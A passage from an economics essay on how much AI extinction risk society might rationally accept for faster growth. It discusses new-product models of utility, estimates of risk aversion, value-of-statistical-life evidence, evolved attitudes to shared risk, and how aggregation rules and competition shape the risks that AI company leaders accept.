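| 1.1% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 51% |
| 2% or more | any risk below 100% |

These high risks depend on new products raising the ceiling at the same rate forever, which is as strong an assumption as a constant γ. But a one-time doubling of the product range when the AI arrives would also justify a risk of about 50 percent, because it would roughly double the utility of every future year.

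New products could also make a rich society less safe. Trammell points out that appealing new products would weaken the incentive to spend more on safety as people get richer, so those who care most about the distant future may want to delay such products.

### Objections to the new-products model

The gap between a γ of 2 and a γ of 4 arises only when economists compare the average interest rate with average growth. Most of the saving studies measure something else: how much faster consumption grows when the interest rate rises. Rearranging Trammell's formula gives

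consumption growth = product growth + (interest − impatience) / γ.

Steady product growth therefore changes only the constant of the regression, and the slope is still 1 divided by the true γ. Havranek's corrected ψ of one third would then mean a γ of 3 for a fixed range of products, which is higher than the ordinary Ramsey rule gives in the example. But happiness surveys, which compare people who can buy the same products in the same year, give a γ of only 1.26.

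Trammell doesn't claim that new products are the main reason for the equity premium puzzle, and he mentions that habits and the wish to keep up with richer neighbours have similar effects. In each case an extra dollar keeps more of its value as the economy grows, so we can't use interest rates to tell the three explanations apart, even though they differ greatly in what they imply growth is worth.

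Scanlon's *New goods and asset prices* (2019) reaches a similar result with a separate model. In it, growth in the number of product groups raises the future value of money and lowers the safe interest rate, and unexpected changes in brands and quality make shares riskier. The model supports the claim that new products could affect asset prices, but it doesn't establish how much they improve people's lives.

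A new product raises the ceiling only if the old ones can't replace it. Many growth models since Paul Romer's 1990 paper assume that old products can replace new ones, so enough horses would make up for having no medicine. Variety can even look harmful in such models because it spreads research over more goods. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in consumption. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt that the spread of research over more products explains why growth hasn't accelerated. Trammell accepts that some goods can replace others, and his argument requires only that some can't be replaced.

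### Measuring what variety is worth

One way economists value a new product is to estimate its reservation price, the price at which nobody would buy it, and treat the product's arrival as a fall from that price to the actual one. The result depends heavily on the assumed demand curve. Diewert and Feenstra, in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compare a method that uses a straight-line approximation with one that sets the reservation price at infinity, and find that the second gives larger gains. Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, instead run experiments in which people make real choices about giving up goods such as Facebook or smartphone cameras.

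Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts that perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual problem of new goods, but only if people spent their budgets in the same proportions at every income. In fact the proportions change with income, and this can make measured growth a poor guide to welfare. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose number grows by only 1 percent a year. As people tire of extra food, they spend more on quartets, and measured growth gradually falls towards 1 percent. The quartets make people better off, yet measured consumption eventually falls below what it would have been without them. A planner therefore can't tell from a forecast of 10 percent growth alone how much life will improve. After 25 years of growth at 30 percent, consumption would be about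 a thousand times higher, and Trammell writes that he has "no idea" how people would then value variety against quantity.

Trammell and Jones try to avoid measuring products at all. The value of a statistical life is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the marginal utility of money, and marginal utility grows at the rate of impatience minus the interest rate. So

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + impatience − interest rate.

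The formula uses neither γ nor consumption. Between 1940 and 2024, the VSL in the United States grew by about 6 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent, and Trammell and Jones set impatience at 1 percent. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. A second version of the calculation gives about fivefold. If utility is instead calculated from consumption growth using an unchanging utility curve, it roughly doubles.

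This is the best available evidence that new and better goods have raised the ceiling, but it is fragile. Trammell and Jones report that if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their sevenfold calculation also implies that utility has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. The change in trend around 1980 may come from the data, since they use Costa and Kahn's estimates up to 1980 and a single government figure for 2024.

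### A risk that everyone shares

Extinction raises a different problem from very high incomes because people reveal γ and v through decisions about their own money and lives, which usually involve small risks. A 1 in 20 chance of extinction is 5,000 times the 1 in 100,000 risk in the Environmental Protection Agency's example, and extinction would kill everyone at once. Jones's model treats personal and shared risks alike because a 10 percent chance of dying is the same to each individual in both cases.

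Natural selection might favour greater aversion to shared risks than to individual ones, an argument for which Growiec and Prettner cite Robson and Samuelson (2011), *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*. Suppose each animal has an even chance of one or three offspring and then dies. If each animal's luck is independent, the average is two, and the population grows 1,024-fold in ten generations. If all the animals in a generation share the same luck, a typical run has five good generations and five bad ones, and the population grows only 3⁵ = 243-fold. Animals that avoided the shared gamble and always had 1.8 offspring would do better, with their population growing 357-fold.

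When risks are shared, selection in this model favours animals that maximise the average logarithm of their number of offspring. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so they would accept no chance of their line dying out. Yet their choices about smaller gambles would hardly reveal this. If we replace the number of offspring with Jones's utility, sharing the risk adds only 1/v, or about 0.17, to relative risk aversion over consumption. An accurate estimate of γ could therefore fail to reveal a complete refusal to risk extinction.

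Later work makes the evolutionary argument less general. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, discuss a challenge from Robatto and Szentes. If a population grows by either 0 or 2 percent a year, compounding continuously, it grows as fast in the long run as one that grows steadily at 1 percent, so selection neither favours nor disfavours the shared risk. When Robson and Samuelson add ages to the model, rare shared changes in death rates raise long-run growth, so evolution would favour some shared risks of dying.

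Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, treat catastrophes that kill many people at once separately from temporary rises in death rates, and find less tolerance for shared risk when the risk is a catastrophe. For example, a 10 percent chance in each generation that half the population dies slows long-run growth as much as a certain loss of 6.7 percent each generation, although the average loss is 5 percent.

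Even this doesn't establish that people evolved a special fear of human extinction. Selection favors caution when cautious families survive disasters that kill reckless ones, but a disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors to pass on their attitudes. If people did evolve such a fear, a planner would still need an ethical reason to act on it.

Asset prices may contain some evidence about attitudes to shared risk, because a crash hits many investors together. *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity* (Robson and Orr, 2021) suggests that an evolved aversion to shared risk helps to explain why people hold so few stocks. If that is right, the high γ that economists infer from stock prices partly reflects a dislike of shared losses, so it isn't a good measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

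In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient. People who expect humanity to end soon have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

### Whose γ counts

Surveys find very different values of γ among ordinary people, and a planner has to combine them somehow. Suppose a third of the population has a γ of 1, a third has 2 and a third has 3, and v is 6 for all of them. In Jones's one-time model, the highest risk that society accepts for 10 percent growth depends on how it decides:

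| Decision rule | Highest accepted risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 1.9% |
| A majority decides | 4.9% |
| A planner adds up everyone's welfare | 18% |
| The least cautious third decides | 36% |

Adding up welfare gives an answer much closer to that of the least cautious third than a majority vote does, because these people expect to gain so much. A planner who adds up welfare would therefore accept a 15 percent risk that two thirds of the population rejects. This follows from the usual definition of a social planner, but many people would want a majority to be able to refuse a gamble with their lives. Heller and Nehama suggest that evolution may favour a mixture of attitudes, with relative risk aversion towards shared risks spread between 0 and 2. A population is less likely to lose everything if only some of its members take a dangerous option, but a mixture of attitudes does not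 give this protection when one decision commits everybody.

Growiec and Prettner think such a decision will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies. They argue that these people's public appearances and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, but they offer no measurements. They also note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to develop AI. In Jones's model, a person with average consumption who accepts a 10 percent risk for faster growth must have a γ of at most about 1.5, and one who accepts 25 percent must have a γ of at most about 1.1.

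If γ is 2, richer people should be more cautious. Someone who consumes $4 million a year would accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 2,100. So if the heads of AI companies knowingly accept much larger risks, they either have a lower γ or want something other than consumption, such as longer lives, fame or a place in history.

Competition could also explain their choices. Suppose the head of a company believes that its AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that a rival will otherwise build one with a 15 percent risk. Building first would then reduce the risk, so even someone with a γ of 10 would do it. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that leaders may feel forced to gamble in this way, and suggest that a γ of 1 or less could partly represent these pressures in a model. That might help predict what leaders will do, but a planner deciding what risk is worth taking shouldn't use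 a lower γ merely because companies are racing each other.
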